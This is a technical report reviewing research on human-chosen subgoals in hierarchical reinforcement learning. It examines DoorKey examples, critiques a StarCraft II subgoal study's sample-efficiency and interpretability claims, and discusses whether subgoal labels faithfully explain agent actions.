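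These results apply only partly to subgoals that people choose. Nachum and colleagues made each subgoal a position because they knew that position mattered in these tasks, but the agent learned which positions to aim for. The flat method that walked to random positions also relied on their knowledge that position mattered. Walking to random positions is also a reasonable way to search a floor, whereas a random target in DoorKey would seldom be "hold the key". A person who names the key gives the agent information that it would otherwise need better exploration to find. Nachum and colleagues also note that they did not test whether hierarchy helps an agent transfer skills between tasks, or whether their conclusions hold for other kinds of hierarchy.

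An earlier study, *The Utility of Temporal Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, comes closer to subgoals chosen by a person. Jong, Hester and Stone (2008) gave their agent the doorways of a four-room grid as subgoals. After 20 episodes of ordinary Q-learning, the program built an option for each doorway by replaying the agent's stored experience, and the agent improved markedly. But an agent without options improved just as much when the program replayed the same experience four times to update its ordinary value estimates, which took as many updates as building the options. The improvement therefore came from reusing the data rather than from the subgoals.

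Even correct subgoals can make exploration worse. In another test, an agent that had the four correct subtasks from the start and learned them in parallel with the whole task did much worse than plain Q-learning. Jong and colleagues attribute this to the agent's early exploration, not to its options still changing. A plausible reason is that an agent choosing at random between single steps and trips to doorways spends much of its time on the trips, while the goal is in a corner of the last room.

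Most current algorithms replay stored experience, so newer comparisons usually give both agents the benefit of replay. The study is still a reason to check what else changes when a researcher adds subgoals.

### Subgoals from data and from language models

In *Q-Shaped Options for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (separate from Wibault's work on abstraction described earlier), Wibault, Gorceix and colleagues (2026) trained agents on fixed recordings of 11 simulated walking and manipulation tasks. The agents never explored, so exploration can't explain any improvement. Each agent learns what should count as a subgoal. The program turns a state from a recording and the state some steps later into a short numerical code. The high-level policy outputs such a code, and the low-level policy takes it as input.

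The low-level value estimates push the program to encode any difference between subgoals that calls for different actions. The high-level estimates push it to leave out differences that don't matter, so "two metres down", for example, can have much the same code anywhere in a maze.

The agent with learned codes as subgoals had an average success rate of 54%. The same agent with complete target states as subgoals reached 47%, and the best flat agent 32%. Changing only the definition of a subgoal therefore changed the average success rate by seven percentage points, with no exploration involved. More than half of that difference comes from a single task, a giant maze for a simulated humanoid, where the agent succeeded 90% of the time with learned codes and 44% with complete target states. Complete target states did better on three of the 11 tasks. On the smallest button puzzle, a flat agent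 solved every test, while the agent with learned codes solved 72%.

Wibault and colleagues did not test subgoals chosen by people, but their results suggest that a good subgoal should leave out some details of the target state. In DoorKey, a complete target state would specify the agent's exact square and direction as well as the key. The subgoal "hold the key" leaves out the square and direction, so the agent can treat many situations alike. But leaving out too much can hurt performance. When the researchers let only the high-level estimates shape the code, success on a task with two cubes fell from 70% to 47%. They suspect that the code had lost details the low-level policy needed.

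A different approach starts with a list of subgoals and lets the agent discover how they depend on each other. Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Targeted Causal Interventions*, give the example of a craftsman who has to make a pickaxe. The craftsman knows that wood, stone and pickaxes exist but not how to make a pickaxe. Their method would work like this:

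1. The agent learns to collect wood and stone, which have no requirements.
2. It collects stone on purpose and then acts at random, to find out whether having stone makes anything new possible. Nothing happens.
3. It does the same with both stone and wood. Now it sometimes makes a pickaxe, so the program records both materials as requirements.
4. The agent practises making a pickaxe until it can do so reliably.

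With a longer list, the program also estimates how much each subgoal contributes to the final goal and explores the most promising ones first. According to the theory, if $n$ subgoals form a tree of dependencies, the amount of exploration needed grows at least as fast as $n^2$ in random order, but no faster than $(\log n)^2$ with targeted exploration. This assumes that the program makes no mistakes about the dependencies. A person who lists only the subgoals that lead to the final goal would also keep the agent from wasting time on irrelevant ones.

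In a two-dimensional version of Minecraft, the targeted agent learned faster than five earlier methods. Its dependency graph still contained 12.3 errors on average, about half missing links and half false ones. Khorasani and colleagues also ran a version in which the graph and the order of exploration were always right, as an upper limit. A person who knew the recipes could write such a graph, so this version comes closest to an agent with human subgoals, which they did not test directly.

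In the direct comparisons described earlier, in TextCraft and on the robot-arm tasks of Protopapa and colleagues, subgoals from people were not clearly better than subgoals from programs. On familiar tasks, a language model can probably name the same steps as a person, because text about keys and doors is common. A person should have more of an advantage when the task depends on a local detail, such as a door that sticks, but neither comparison tested this.

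### What a poor choice costs

Imagine a version of DoorKey with two keys that fit the same door, and a gap in the wall that the designer has overlooked. Every action costs 1, with no discounting. The designer's hierarchy has three subtasks, which the agent must complete in order: hold a key, open the door, reach the goal. The agent has three possible routes:

| Route | Actions to get the key | Actions to open the door | Actions to reach the goal | Total |
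|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through the gap | None | None | 8 | 8 |
| With the far key | 5 | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| With the near key | 3 | 9 | 4 | 16 |

The best policy goes through the gap and takes 8 actions, but the hierarchy rules it out because the agent must first get a key and open the door. The best policy the hierarchy allows, called the hierarchically optimal policy, uses the far key and takes 12 actions. An agent that solves each subtask separately will take the near key, because that is the quickest way to complete "hold a key" on its own. The resulting policy is recursively optimal and takes 16 actions.

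The designer can reduce the number of actions from 16 to 12 without changing the subgoals. One way is to add pseudo-rewards, which in the two-door example are −7 for ending the first subtask with the far key and −13 for ending it with the near one.

The designer could instead name a particular key. Dietterich points out that a subtask with only one end state can't cause this kind of loss. But the designer then has to choose the right key. An agent told to take the near key would need 16 actions even if it carried out the designer's plan perfectly.

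The program can also work out the values itself. In the method of Marthi and colleagues, the parent task supplies the value of each state in which a subtask might end, so the agent would learn that the far key leaves it closer to the door. They compared this method with a recursively optimal learner in a taxi puzzle on a 6×6 grid with two passengers. The recursively optimal learner ended up with a slightly worse policy. It took generous passengers to remote places too often, because it didn't account for where the taxi would be afterwards. The loss could be much larger in a task where a bad ending can't be undone.

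None of these changes lets the agent use the gap. To allow that, the designer would have to change the hierarchy or use a method that doesn't force the agent to follow it, such as potential-based shaping or the planned subgoals of Jewett and Saisubramanian. With these methods, poor subgoals lengthen training, because the bonuses at first draw the agent towards the keys and the door, but they don't permanently limit how well it can perform.

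### How accurate does an abstraction have to be?

A designer who writes an abstraction would like to know beforehand how much it could cost. Cipollone, Iocchi and Leonetti (2025), in *Realizable Abstractions*, prove a limit on the loss for abstractions that meet two conditions. The limit holds even in comparison with the best flat policy. In their framework, an abstraction divides the states into regions and predicts how the agent can move between them and how much reward it can collect in each. The conditions are:

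- The predictions must be achievable. For every abstract move, and every state in which the agent might enter a region, there must be a low-level policy that does almost as well as predicted.
- The predictions must not be pessimistic. If a low-level policy can achieve something, the model must contain an abstract action that predicts at least as much.

A single number describes how reliably and how quickly the agent can reach the next region. If the agent is certain to arrive after $t$ steps, the number is $\gamma^t$. Suppose $\gamma = 0.95$ and the model of the two-key puzzle has a single region for "holding a key". An agent that enters this region at the far key can open the door in 3 actions, which gives $0.95^3 \approx 0.86$. From the near key it needs 9 actions, which gives $0.95^9 \approx 0.63$. To never underestimate the number, the model must predict at least 0.86, which is 0.23 too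 high for an agent with the near key.

The designer can remove this error by splitting the region into "holding the far key" and "holding the near key". A planner would then choose the far key. The model may also base its predictions on the region the agent has just left, which helps when different entrances connect to different regions. That wouldn't help here, because the agent enters from the same region whichever key it takes.

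The overlooked gap breaks the second condition. The agent can get from the first room to the second without a key, but the model predicts that it can't. The guarantee then doesn't apply, which makes sense, because the planner would never consider the best route.

When both conditions hold, the loss is at most

$$\frac{a(1-\bar\gamma) + b\,n}{(1-\gamma)(1-\bar\gamma)}$$

Here $n$ is the number of regions and $\bar\gamma$ the discount factor in the abstract model. The largest overestimate of the reward in any region is $a$, and the largest overestimate of the number for reaching the next region is $b$. (Cipollone and colleagues scale both errors by $1-\gamma$, so their formula looks slightly different.)

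This limit allows some error in principle but is very loose. In this setting the reward at each step is between 0 and 1, so with $\gamma = 0.95$ no policy can have a return above 20. With five regions, $\bar\gamma = 0.95$, perfectly predicted rewards and an error of 0.01 in the predictions about moves, the limit on the loss is $0.05 / 0.0025 = 20$, the entire possible return. To guarantee a loss of at most 1, the designer would need an error no larger than 0.0005. The actual loss may be much smaller, since the limit covers the worst case.

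Cipollone and colleagues also describe a learning algorithm that can correct some mistakes. It starts with the designer's abstraction and learns a low-level policy for each abstract move it needs. If the agent collects much less reward than the model predicts, the algorithm lowers the prediction and makes a new plan, so the designer's initial reward estimates can be far too high. But it cannot redraw the regions, so it could not separate the two keys. Cipollone and colleagues prove a limit on the number of episodes in which the agent performs badly, but they did no experiments.

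An abstraction can meet both conditions and still be useless. Cipollone and colleagues prove that every task is a perfect abstraction of itself, but using a task as its own abstraction saves no work. They also show that the high-level problem can't have a shorter horizon if the agent can leave some region in a single step. This applies to a DoorKey plan that includes both "be near the key" and "hold the key", because an agent facing the key can pick it up in one action. Larger regions avoid this problem, but they can be too large, as the room abstraction was in tasks with only one room.

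## What did the StarCraft II study show about learning speed and interpretability?

Xu, Huang and colleagues (2020) claim in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning in StarCraft II with Human Expertise in Subgoals Selection* that human-specified subgoals speed up learning and make the agent's behavior easier to explain. They base both claims on one experiment.

### Two minigames and a hand-made curriculum

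StarCraft II is a real-time strategy game in which players gather resources, construct buildings, train soldiers and fight. A full match is very hard for a learning agent, so Vinyals, Ewalds and colleagues (2017) introduced seven minigames, each with a small map, a time limit and its own score. Xu and colleagues chose the two minigames in which trained agents had fallen furthest short of human experts.

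In Build Marines, the score is the number of marines (basic infantry) that the agent trains. The agent starts with a base and a few workers. It has to collect minerals, build a supply depot, build barracks and then train marines in them. The depot raises the limit on the number of units, and the agent can't build barracks without one. The agent scores nothing until it has completed the whole chain, so the reward is very sparse.

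In Collect Minerals and Gas, the score is the total amount collected. Workers can mine minerals from the start, but they need a refinery to collect gas. Extra workers cost minerals and speed up the collection of both.

The researchers built a customised minigame for each subtask, with its own reward. They also set a threshold, the average reward at which the agent counts as having learned the subtask:

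| Order | Build Marines | Threshold | Collect Minerals and Gas | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Build supply depots | 7 | Full game, to learn mining | 300 |
| 2 | Build barracks | 7 | Build refineries | 5 |
| 3 | Train marines in ready-made barracks | 7 | Collect gas from ready-made refineries | 5 |
| 4 | Full game | 2 | Build refineries and collect gas | 5 |
| 5 | | | Full game | 500 |

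Training then works as follows:

1. The program divides a budget of 10 million samples equally among the subtasks. Each Build Marines subtask gets 2.5 million and each mining subtask 2 million.
2. The agent plays the current subtask, and PPO, the standard flat algorithm mentioned earlier, updates its network.
3. If the agent's average reward reaches the threshold, the program moves on to the next subtask, which starts with the previous subgoal already achieved.
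4. If the agent uses up its share of samples first, the program moves on anyway.

Xu and colleagues describe the third step as both a curriculum and a form of experience replay. It is closer to a curriculum, which is a series of practice tasks that prepares the agent for the real one. Experience replay normally means storing past experience and learning from it again.

### The scores and their budgets

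Xu and colleagues compare their results with published scores for flat agents. Vinyals and colleagues trained their agents on 600 million samples. In *Relational Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zambaldi, Raposo and colleagues (2018) used 10 billion samples, with a better algorithm and network. The human expert is a professional-level player.

| Player | Samples | Build Marines | Collect Minerals and Gas |
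|---|---|---|---|
| Agent with human subtasks | 3.4 million (marines), 10 million (mining) | 6.7 | 478.5 |
| Flat agent, 2017 | 600 million | 3 | 3,978 |
| Flat agent, 2018 | 10 billion | 123 | 5,055 |
| Human expert | | 133 | 7,566 |

On Build Marines, the agent with subtasks scored more than twice as much as the 2017 agent and used less than a hundredth as many samples. But it built only about one marine for every 20 that the expert built. On mining, it scored about 12% as much as the 2017 agent.

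The two agents' sample efficiency can be compared only at a level both reached, which in Build Marines is 3 marines. These numbers don't show how many samples the agent with subtasks would need to build 100 marines, or whether it would ever do so. On mining, the table shows only that an agent trained on far fewer samples scored much lower, which would be true of most methods.

Even for 3 marines, the ratio of 600 million to 3.4 million doesn't measure the saving. Vinyals and colleagues trained their agents for 600 million, but the flat agent may have reached its final score far sooner. Xu and colleagues describe the 2017 learning curves as spikes followed by plateaus. The 3.4 million depends on the thresholds, because training ends once the agent averages 2 marines in the full game.

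The score of 3 also comes from only one of the 2017 agents. That agent is a reasonable comparison because Xu and colleagues copied its network design, but a flat agent with memory averaged 6, and a method called random search averaged 8. Random search creates many networks with random weights, plays 20 games with each and keeps the best, without training any of them. Xu and colleagues tested their best agent on 30 games and give 6.24 in brackets after its average, presumably the standard deviation. If so, the standard error is about 1.1 marines, which is too large to distinguish 6.7 from either 6 or 8. Random search also had the 600-million-step budget, so its score doesn't show that it is more efficient, but 6.7 is a low score if an untrained network can average 8.

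The time limits also cast doubt on the scores. Xu and colleagues give 450 seconds for Build Marines and 900 for mining, while *Community mini-games for pySC2 Starcraft II Learning Environment*, a public list of these scenarios, gives 900 and 420. They may have swapped the two limits. If they didn't, the agent had half the usual time to train marines and more than twice the usual time to mine, so its scores aren't comparable with the others.

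### What would a flat agent have done with 10 million samples?

Xu and colleagues did not train a flat agent on the training budget they used for their own agents. One of their agents took about an hour and a half to train on a single desktop graphics card, so five flat agents would probably have taken only a day. Two other sources give some idea of the likely result.

The closest experiment for Build Marines is in *A Narration-based Reward Shaping Approach using Grounded Natural Language Commands* (Waytowich, Barton and colleagues, 2019), which trained several agents for 90 million steps each with the same algorithm and settings. A flat agent with only the game's own reward made 10 to 12 marines per game early in training, then fell back to about 5. Another agent received extra reward for completing each subtask a person had specified, such as building a supply depot. It reached 30 to 35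 marines per game within the first 10 million steps and stayed there.

This is much better evidence that human subtasks speed up learning on Build Marines, because both agents had the same budget. However, the improvement came from extra reward in the full game, without a hierarchy or separate practice maps. The flat agent's early scores were also higher than the 6.7 that Xu and colleagues' best agent scored. The two studies used different algorithms and networks, so this comparison doesn't prove that the hand-made curriculum did harm, but it makes it hard to assume that a flat agent would have scored close to zero at 10 million samples.

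For mining, the evidence points against the curriculum. Xu and colleagues built their agent on *Reaver* (Ring, 2018), an open-source program for training StarCraft II agents. Ring's flat agent averaged 2,267.5 on this minigame after 16.9 million samples, nearly five times the score of the agent with human subtasks, which had about 10 million. If the flat agent had improved at a constant rate, it would have scored about 1,340 at 10 million samples. Learning is rarely that steady, and Ring used a different algorithm (A2C instead of PPO), so this comparison is only a rough guide.

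An agent can also score well on this minigame by just keeping its starting workers mining. Vinyals and colleagues found that most of their agents did only this. Two of their three networks averaged about 3,350, which is probably close to what the starting workers collect if left alone. The agent with human subtasks collected about a seventh of that, so it may have kept interrupting its workers.

### Differences between agents and between games

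Xu and colleagues trained five agents on Build Marines. The best averaged 6.7 marines and the worst 0.1, and the paper doesn't give the average of all five. Someone who trained a single agent this way could end up with one that almost never makes a marine. Vinyals and colleagues picked their best agent from 100 runs, so reporting the best of five doesn't give Xu and colleagues an unfair advantage.

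The researchers suggest two reasons for the weaker mining result. First, Build Marines mainly requires the agent to learn distinct skills and carry them out in order, while the mining score depends directly on how well the agent performs each skill. Second, collecting resources can earn several thousand points in a subtask, but building refineries earns less than a hundred, and this difference in scale can unbalance the training of a shared network. Rescaling the rewards would be a simple test of the second explanation, but the researchers don't report one.

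The choice of subtasks may also have contributed. Xu and colleagues list producing extra workers as one of the steps in playing the game well, but no subtask teaches it separately. In the 2017 experiments, only the best agent learned to make more workers and send them to mine. The three middle subtasks also give no reward for minerals, so the agent may spend up to 6 million samples on them while its mining gets worse. Xu and colleagues put the full game last to counter this problem, but 2 million samples may not have been enough.

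### Learning curves as a diagnostic

The case for interpretability is based on the agents' learning curves. Each subtask has its own reward, so the researchers could plot a separate curve for each one. The best Build Marines agent improved steadily on all of them. The worst agent improved much less, and its curves were often flat at zero with rare spikes. It failed most clearly at building barracks, where it only occasionally found the right action by chance. In the full game, an agent that can't build barracks can't train marines either, even if it learned to train them when the barracks were already built.

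A flat agent that scores 0.1 produces a single curve close to zero, which doesn't show where in the chain it got stuck. With a curve for each subtask, a developer knows to look at the barracks. They could check that the reward for barracks works, allow more than 2.5 million samples for that subtask, or change the fourth step of the training loop so that the program doesn't move on before the agent has learned to build barracks.

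The curves show where learning failed but not why. The best and worst agents had the same subtasks, so something else made the difference, perhaps luck in early exploration. The diagnosis is plausible but untested, because Xu and colleagues didn't give the worst agent more practice with barracks to see whether its final score improved.

A developer could get much of the same information without training on subtasks, by recording how many depots, barracks and marines a flat agent builds in each game. This diagnostic works whether or not the agent learns from the milestones, as long as a person knows which ones to count.

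Xu and colleagues present their method as more than a debugging tool. In their abstract, they say it is effective for explaining the agent's performance, and they mention medicine and law as fields where decisions need to be explainable for ethical and legal reasons. A patient or a defendant would want to know the reason for one particular decision, but the learning curves average over many games, so they can't explain any single action. The study also had no participants, so there is no evidence that the curves help anyone other than the researchers understand the agent.

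### Does the trained agent have a current subgoal?

Xu and colleagues write that the agent learns "subpolicies" and combines them hierarchically, and their background section defines a goal-conditioned policy. But the algorithm they published trains a flat agent on a curriculum. It has a single learner with one set of weights, which PPO keeps updating from one subtask to the next. It has no high-level policy and does not pass subgoals to the network.

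The algorithm therefore outputs no subgoal label while the agent plays. As with reward shaping, a program could add a label such as "build barracks", but the label would not affect the agent's actions.

Waytowich and colleagues' third agent comes closer to having a current subgoal. It works through a list of written instructions, such as "build a supply depot", and its network receives the current instruction as an input. A separate model, trained beforehand on 150,000 pairs of game states and instructions, gives the agent a reward when the game state matches the instruction. After 10 million steps, the agent made 25 to 30 marines, slightly fewer than the agent with hand-written subtask rewards, but it overtook that agent after about 70 million steps. A program could display the current instruction at any moment, but the researchers did not test whether the instruction determined what the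 agent did.

### Later work

Tze-Yun Leong, one of Xu's co-authors, later studied human-defined subgoals with Ma and Vo in *Mixed-Initiative Bayesian Sub-Goal Optimization in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*. They observe that these subgoals often come without information about how they relate to each other, which limits their use when a task has parallel parts or conflicting solutions. Collect Minerals and Gas is such a task, because a worker that collects gas can't mine minerals at the same time. They propose that the person and the program improve the subgoals together.

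Elnabarawy, Arroyo and Wunsch (2020) used human knowledge of Build Marines in a different way. In *StarCraft II Build Order Optimization using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, they wrote a simplified model of the game with 12 quantities, such as the number of workers and the time until the next marine is ready. It has five actions: wait, train a worker, build a depot, build barracks and train a marine. At each step, a search program tries out possible continuations in this model and picks an action. Without any training, the program made 84 to 94 marines with 2 to 10 search iterations per step, but none with only one iteration. The researchers ran each setting once.

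This expert abstraction requires the person to know roughly how fast workers collect minerals and how long everything takes to build, in addition to listing the subtasks. But for a game with known rules, that knowledge helped far more than the curriculum did. Much of the flat agents' training goes into discovering rules that a person could have written down, which helps explain their sample counts.

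Liu, Pang and colleagues also apply hierarchy to the full game in *On Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Full-length Game of StarCraft II*. They extract sequences of actions from expert players' recordings, which makes the agent's set of choices about ten times smaller. Waytowich and colleagues report that an earlier system by members of this team won 93% of its games against a built-in opponent after two days of training. That system combined a hierarchy with a hand-written reward, so the win rate doesn't show how much the hierarchy contributed. *SC2Arena and StarEvolve* (2025) introduced a benchmark in which language-model agents can play against each other.

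## What can a named subgoal explain about an action?

Suppose the DoorKey agent is holding the key, its current subgoal is "unlock the door", and it turns left. Someone watching could ask several questions about that turn:

| Question | A possible answer | Where the answer comes from |
|---|---|---|
| What is the turn for? | Unlocking the door | The subgoal label |
| Why is the agent going for the door now? | It has the key, and the door is the next step | The high-level policy |
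| Why did it turn left instead of moving forward? | The door is on its left | The low-level policy |
| What information did it use? | Its own position and the door's | The inputs to both policies |
| What would have changed its choice? | A door on the right, or not having the key | Both policies |

A subgoal explanation answers "why this action?" by naming the subgoal the action serves, such as "unlock the door". Someone who knows that the agent is heading for the door has a rough idea of what to expect. But the label stays the same until the door is unlocked, even if the agent turns right and walks in a circle, so on its own it can't explain why the agent turned left.

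How hard it is to explain why the agent chose a subgoal depends on the high-level policy. If the designer wrote a fixed list of subgoals, the agent pursues the door because it has the key and the door is next on the list. In h-DQN, where a neural network chooses the subgoal, the only ready answer is that the network gave this subgoal the highest value. The high-level policy can also be written as code. In MaestroMotif, an agent that Klissarov and colleagues describe for the dungeon game NetHack, a language model writes this code and neural networks learn the individual skills. A programmer could look up which condition triggered a skill, but not why the skill's network chose a particular move.

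When agents pick subgoals out of recordings, Klissarov and colleagues see "limited transparency into why particular states are chosen" and into how those states influence the policy. This doesn't apply to subgoals that a person wrote, since one can ask the person why each is on the list. But a similar problem arises when a network chooses from the list, because the person doesn't know why the network chose "unlock the door" at a particular moment.

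The last two questions are the hardest to answer. In DoorKey the door is always part of the wall between the rooms, so the low-level policy might steer by the wall and hardly use the door's position. The label would be the same whichever it used, so finding out would require changing what the agent sees and watching what it does.

### Labels, plans and values

The simplest explanation is the current subgoal's label, as in the h-DQN screenshots that mark the chosen object in red. A subgoal without a name can sometimes be shown as a picture. Klissarov and colleagues give the example of Director, an agent whose learned model of the world can turn its internal goals into images. The user must then work out which part of the image matters. A picture of the agent beside an open door could mean "open the door" or "stand here".

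A whole plan also shows the agent's later subgoals, so a user can object before it acts on them. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) lists three systems that work this way, including Lyu and colleagues' system. Plans can also explain failure. One method in the survey goes through a sequence of subgoals to find the first one the agent cannot reach. If a wall enclosed the key in DoorKey, that subgoal would be "hold the key".

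A program can produce subgoal explanations for a flat, non-hierarchical agent after training. Saulières describes two methods. One summarises a finished policy as a set of partly ordered milestones. The other groups the states an action may lead to and presents the groups as subgoals.

Another kind of explanation shows how the agent values each possible subgoal. h-DQN already computes these values to choose a subgoal. In an invented example, the values at the start of DoorKey might be 0.7 for holding the key, 0.3 for unlocking the door and 0.1 for reaching the goal. A user could see from these numbers which subgoal the agent chose and whether the choice was close. If the subgoals are places, a program can colour each place on a map by its value. This would suit an agent like Dot-to-Dot, a robot-arm system in Saulières's survey whose high-level policy generates one subgoal after another. But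 the map would not show why the agent values one place more than another.

Reward decomposition gives part of that reason. The designer splits the reward into types that people can understand, and the agent learns a separate value for each type. Saulières cites a method by Rietz and colleagues that combines this with a hierarchy to explain single actions as well as the overall policy. In DoorKey, the designer might give one reward for getting to the door and a penalty for bumping into walls. Suppose the values are as follows:

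| Action | Getting to the door | Bumping into walls | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn left | 0.8 | −0.1 | 0.7 |
| Move forward | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |

The agent turns left because the gain of 0.2 for the door outweighs the loss of 0.1 for bumps. This comparison answers the third question in the first table, which a subgoal label can't do. It doesn't show what in its input led the network to score the left turn higher for reaching the door.

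### A chance of success for each subtask

*Explaining Agent's Decision-making in a Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Scenario* (Muñoz, Portugal and colleagues, 2022) explains actions by their chance of success. In its 10×10 grid, a spaceship has to escape from a corner with four black holes, collect a shield and then enter a wormhole. The researchers made each step a subtask and trained the agent on each one separately.

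Their method, called memory-based because it keeps a record of past episodes, works like this:

1. Each time the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, the program adds 1 to a total count, $T_t(s,a)$.
2. If the episode ends in success, the program goes back through the recorded moves and adds 1 to a success count, $T_s(s,a)$, for each of them.
3. The estimated chance of success is $P_s(s,a) = T_s(s,a) / T_t(s,a)$.

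Suppose that in one square of the corner, the ship moved down 50 times during training and escaped 30 times. It moved left 20 times and escaped 5 times. Its chance of escaping is then 60% for down and 25% for left. The counts are invented, but the percentages come from an example by Muñoz and colleagues. If a user asks why the ship didn't go left, the program inserts these two percentages into a ready-made sentence about escaping the black holes.

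The subtask makes this answer more informative, because a 60% chance of escaping the corner is about the next few moves, while the chance of getting home depends on everything the ship does later.

However, the 60% applies to training, not to the trained agent. The ship always moves in the direction the agent chooses, and the exit is two squares below it, so an agent that moves down twice escapes every time. The figure is lower because the agent often made a random move into a black hole during training. Muñoz and colleagues set the exploration rate to 0.7, which normally means 70% of moves are random.

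Also, the agent chooses its actions using a neural network's action values, not these percentages. The program keeps the counts separately. The values and the percentages will often favour the same move, but "because left has only a 25% chance" doesn't describe the calculation that led the agent to go down.

For the mission as a whole, Muñoz and colleagues take the plain average of the three subtasks' tables. This can give badly misleading numbers. Consider the last move into the wormhole, with the shield on board:

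- In the table for the wormhole subtask, its chance of success is 100%.
- In the table for the shield subtask, it is 0%, because entering the wormhole without the shield destroys the ship.
- In the table for the first subtask, it is presumably also 0%, because that training ends as soon as the ship leaves the corner.

The average is about 33%, even though the move always works. Muñoz and colleagues think it is correct that no move in the combined table reaches 100%, since no single move guarantees getting home. But the last move guarantees it if the ship has the shield. The table can't show this because it records only the ship's position.

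Multiplying the agent's chances of completing each remaining subtask, given that it has completed the earlier ones, would give a better estimate. If the chances for DoorKey's three subtasks were 90%, 80% and 50%, the agent would finish the whole task 36% of the time. The average is 73%, which would make the agent look twice as reliable as it is. Muñoz and colleagues intend their explanations for people who know nothing about machine learning, but they did not test them on anyone.

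### Why surveys call hierarchical policies interpretable

Saulières reviews more than 250 papers and sorts them by what they explain and how. The survey places hierarchical policies among the "inherently understandable" ones, together with rules, decision trees, graphs, equations and programs. Policies belong in this group because of their form, which should let someone explain each decision by looking at the policy.

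A small decision tree meets this criterion, since a user can follow the tests that led to any action. Most hierarchical agents in this report meet it only at the high level, if at all. h-DQN is one of the 20 hierarchical works that Saulières lists, but a user could not learn why the agent turned left by looking at its two networks.

Klissarov and colleagues write that only some hierarchical methods produce interpretable behaviour. Their example is a robot whose skills have names like "reach the stairs", which are much easier to follow than the forces at its joints. Saulières goes too far in claiming that hierarchical learning and related areas "bring interpretability by default". Earlier in the same survey, Saulières acknowledges that researchers developed hierarchical reinforcement learning for performance and generalisation, and counts only 12 of the 20 works as focusing on interpretability.

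Qing, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, also group hierarchical agents with decision trees and logic rules, in a category where the agent's inner logic should be transparent and easy to understand throughout training and testing. But two of the definitions of explainability they collect are based on how well a person can understand a decision and how consistently a person can predict the result, rather than on the agent's architecture.

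To test whether a subgoal explains an action under the second definition, one would have to show people the current subgoal and ask them what the agent will do next. "Unlock the door" should help them predict where the agent will end up. It would help them less in predicting the next move, especially if two routes to the door are equally short.

Few researchers run tests of this kind. Of the 238 papers in Saulières's survey that deal directly with explainable reinforcement learning, only 55 (23%) include a user study. The surveys' classification of hierarchical policies is therefore based mainly on what the policies look like. Their appearance is a reason to expect that people will understand them, but it is not evidence that people do.

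### Does it help that people chose the words?

There is a good argument that human-chosen subgoals explain more than learned ones. Krajna, Brcic and colleagues (2022), in *Explainability in reinforcement learning*, point out that an explanation depends on what the listener already knows. Their example is a man with lung problems who lives near a waste incinerator. A listener who knows his address needs to hear that the smoke carries harmful particles, while one who already knows about the particles needs to hear where he lives.

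Krajna and colleagues add that a machine's numbers and pixels have to be connected to concepts people already have. A subgoal like "hold the key" is such a concept from the start, whereas someone has to interpret a learned string of numbers.

This argument is about vocabulary, though, and a program can also choose subgoals in a vocabulary that people understand. In Demin and Ponomaryov (2022), *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning with Multilevel Subgoal Discovery*, the agent learns rules about its environment in terms of what its sensors detect. It looks for conditions that make its existing policies more efficient if it achieves them first, and adds these conditions to its rules as new subgoals. A person who understands the sensor terms can read these subgoals.

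The words in an explanation also have to be familiar to the person who gets it. Krajna and colleagues note that doctors would want medical concepts, while patients would probably prefer everyday language. A StarCraft player knows why an agent needs barracks, but someone who has never played may not. Subgoals defined by an expert may therefore be clear mainly to other experts.

A more serious problem is that a familiar word may stand for an unfamiliar condition. Prakash, Waytowich and colleagues (2022), in *Towards an Interpretable Hierarchical Agent Framework using Semantic Goals*, provide a good test case. They describe the goals of a simulated robot arm with four yes-or-no conditions: whether two blocks are close, whether one is above the other, whether a block is in the bin and whether the arm is holding it. With a red and a green block and no bin, five answers describe the situation:

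| Condition | Answer |
|---|---|
| Red and green are close | No |
| Red is above green | No |
| Green is above red | No |
| The arm is holding red | Yes |
| The arm is holding green | No |

A planner uses these conditions to produce a list of steps, such as "pick up red" and "put red near green". A person can read the list, reorder it or add a step before the low-level policy carries out the steps. The plan for tidying away four blocks on a desk has eight steps, and a person could take over some of them. The hierarchical agent completed 90–100% of its test episodes on each of eight tasks. Prakash and colleagues call the framework "very interpretable", but they left studies with people for later.

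They also trained a flat agent whose goals used the same conditions. It completed at most 30% of episodes on seven tasks, but 80% when it had to move two blocks apart, which it had learned to do by knocking one off the table. For most people, "move the blocks apart" implies that both stay on the table, but the program only checked that they were no longer close. Explaining that the agent was "moving the blocks apart" would have been true by the program's definition but misleading to most people.

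The hierarchical agent picked up a block and moved it gently, probably because its plan included picking it up first. A more detailed plan can bring the behaviour closer to what the words suggest. But the plan's labels can still be misleading. In the procedure Prakash and colleagues describe, the low-level policy works on each subgoal for a fixed time before the agent moves on. If the arm fails to grasp the red block in time, the current subgoal could change to "put red near green" while the arm is still empty.

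In these experiments the simulator supplied exact positions, so a designer could look up what "close" meant. For camera images, Prakash and colleagues suggest that another network could learn the conditions from a few labelled examples. The definition of "holding" would then be hidden in that network, which might have learned to recognise a closed gripper next to a block instead of one holding it. Before relying on the label, a designer could have people judge new images and count how often they disagree with the network, particularly when the gripper is closed but empty.

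## Does the named subgoal actually drive the behaviour?

Even when people agree on what a subgoal means, it may not be what caused the agent's behaviour. Suppose a screen shows the subgoal "unlock the door" and the DoorKey agent walks to the door. The subgoal may have caused this, or the low-level policy may have learned to walk to the door whenever the agent holds the key, whatever subgoal it receives. A faithful explanation names what produced the behaviour, so naming the subgoal is faithful only if the subgoal caused the agent to walk to the door.

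Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, distinguish faithful reasoning, which describes how the agent chose its action, from functional reasoning, which improves performance whether or not it describes that choice. They study driving models that write down a decision before they steer. Under their strictest definition, replacing the written decision "lane keeping" with "turn right" must make the car turn right, and the camera image must not be able to restore the original action by another route. A low-level policy can't fully meet this standard, because it has to observe the state, such as where a door is, to reach its subgoal. It is more reasonable to require that the subgoal determine where the agent is heading and the state determine how it gets there.

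There are three ways to test this:

- Reach test: does the agent reach the subgoal it names?
- Swap test: if the agent receives a different subgoal in the same state, does its behaviour change to match?
- Prediction test: does knowing the subgoal help someone predict the next action, compared with knowing the state alone?

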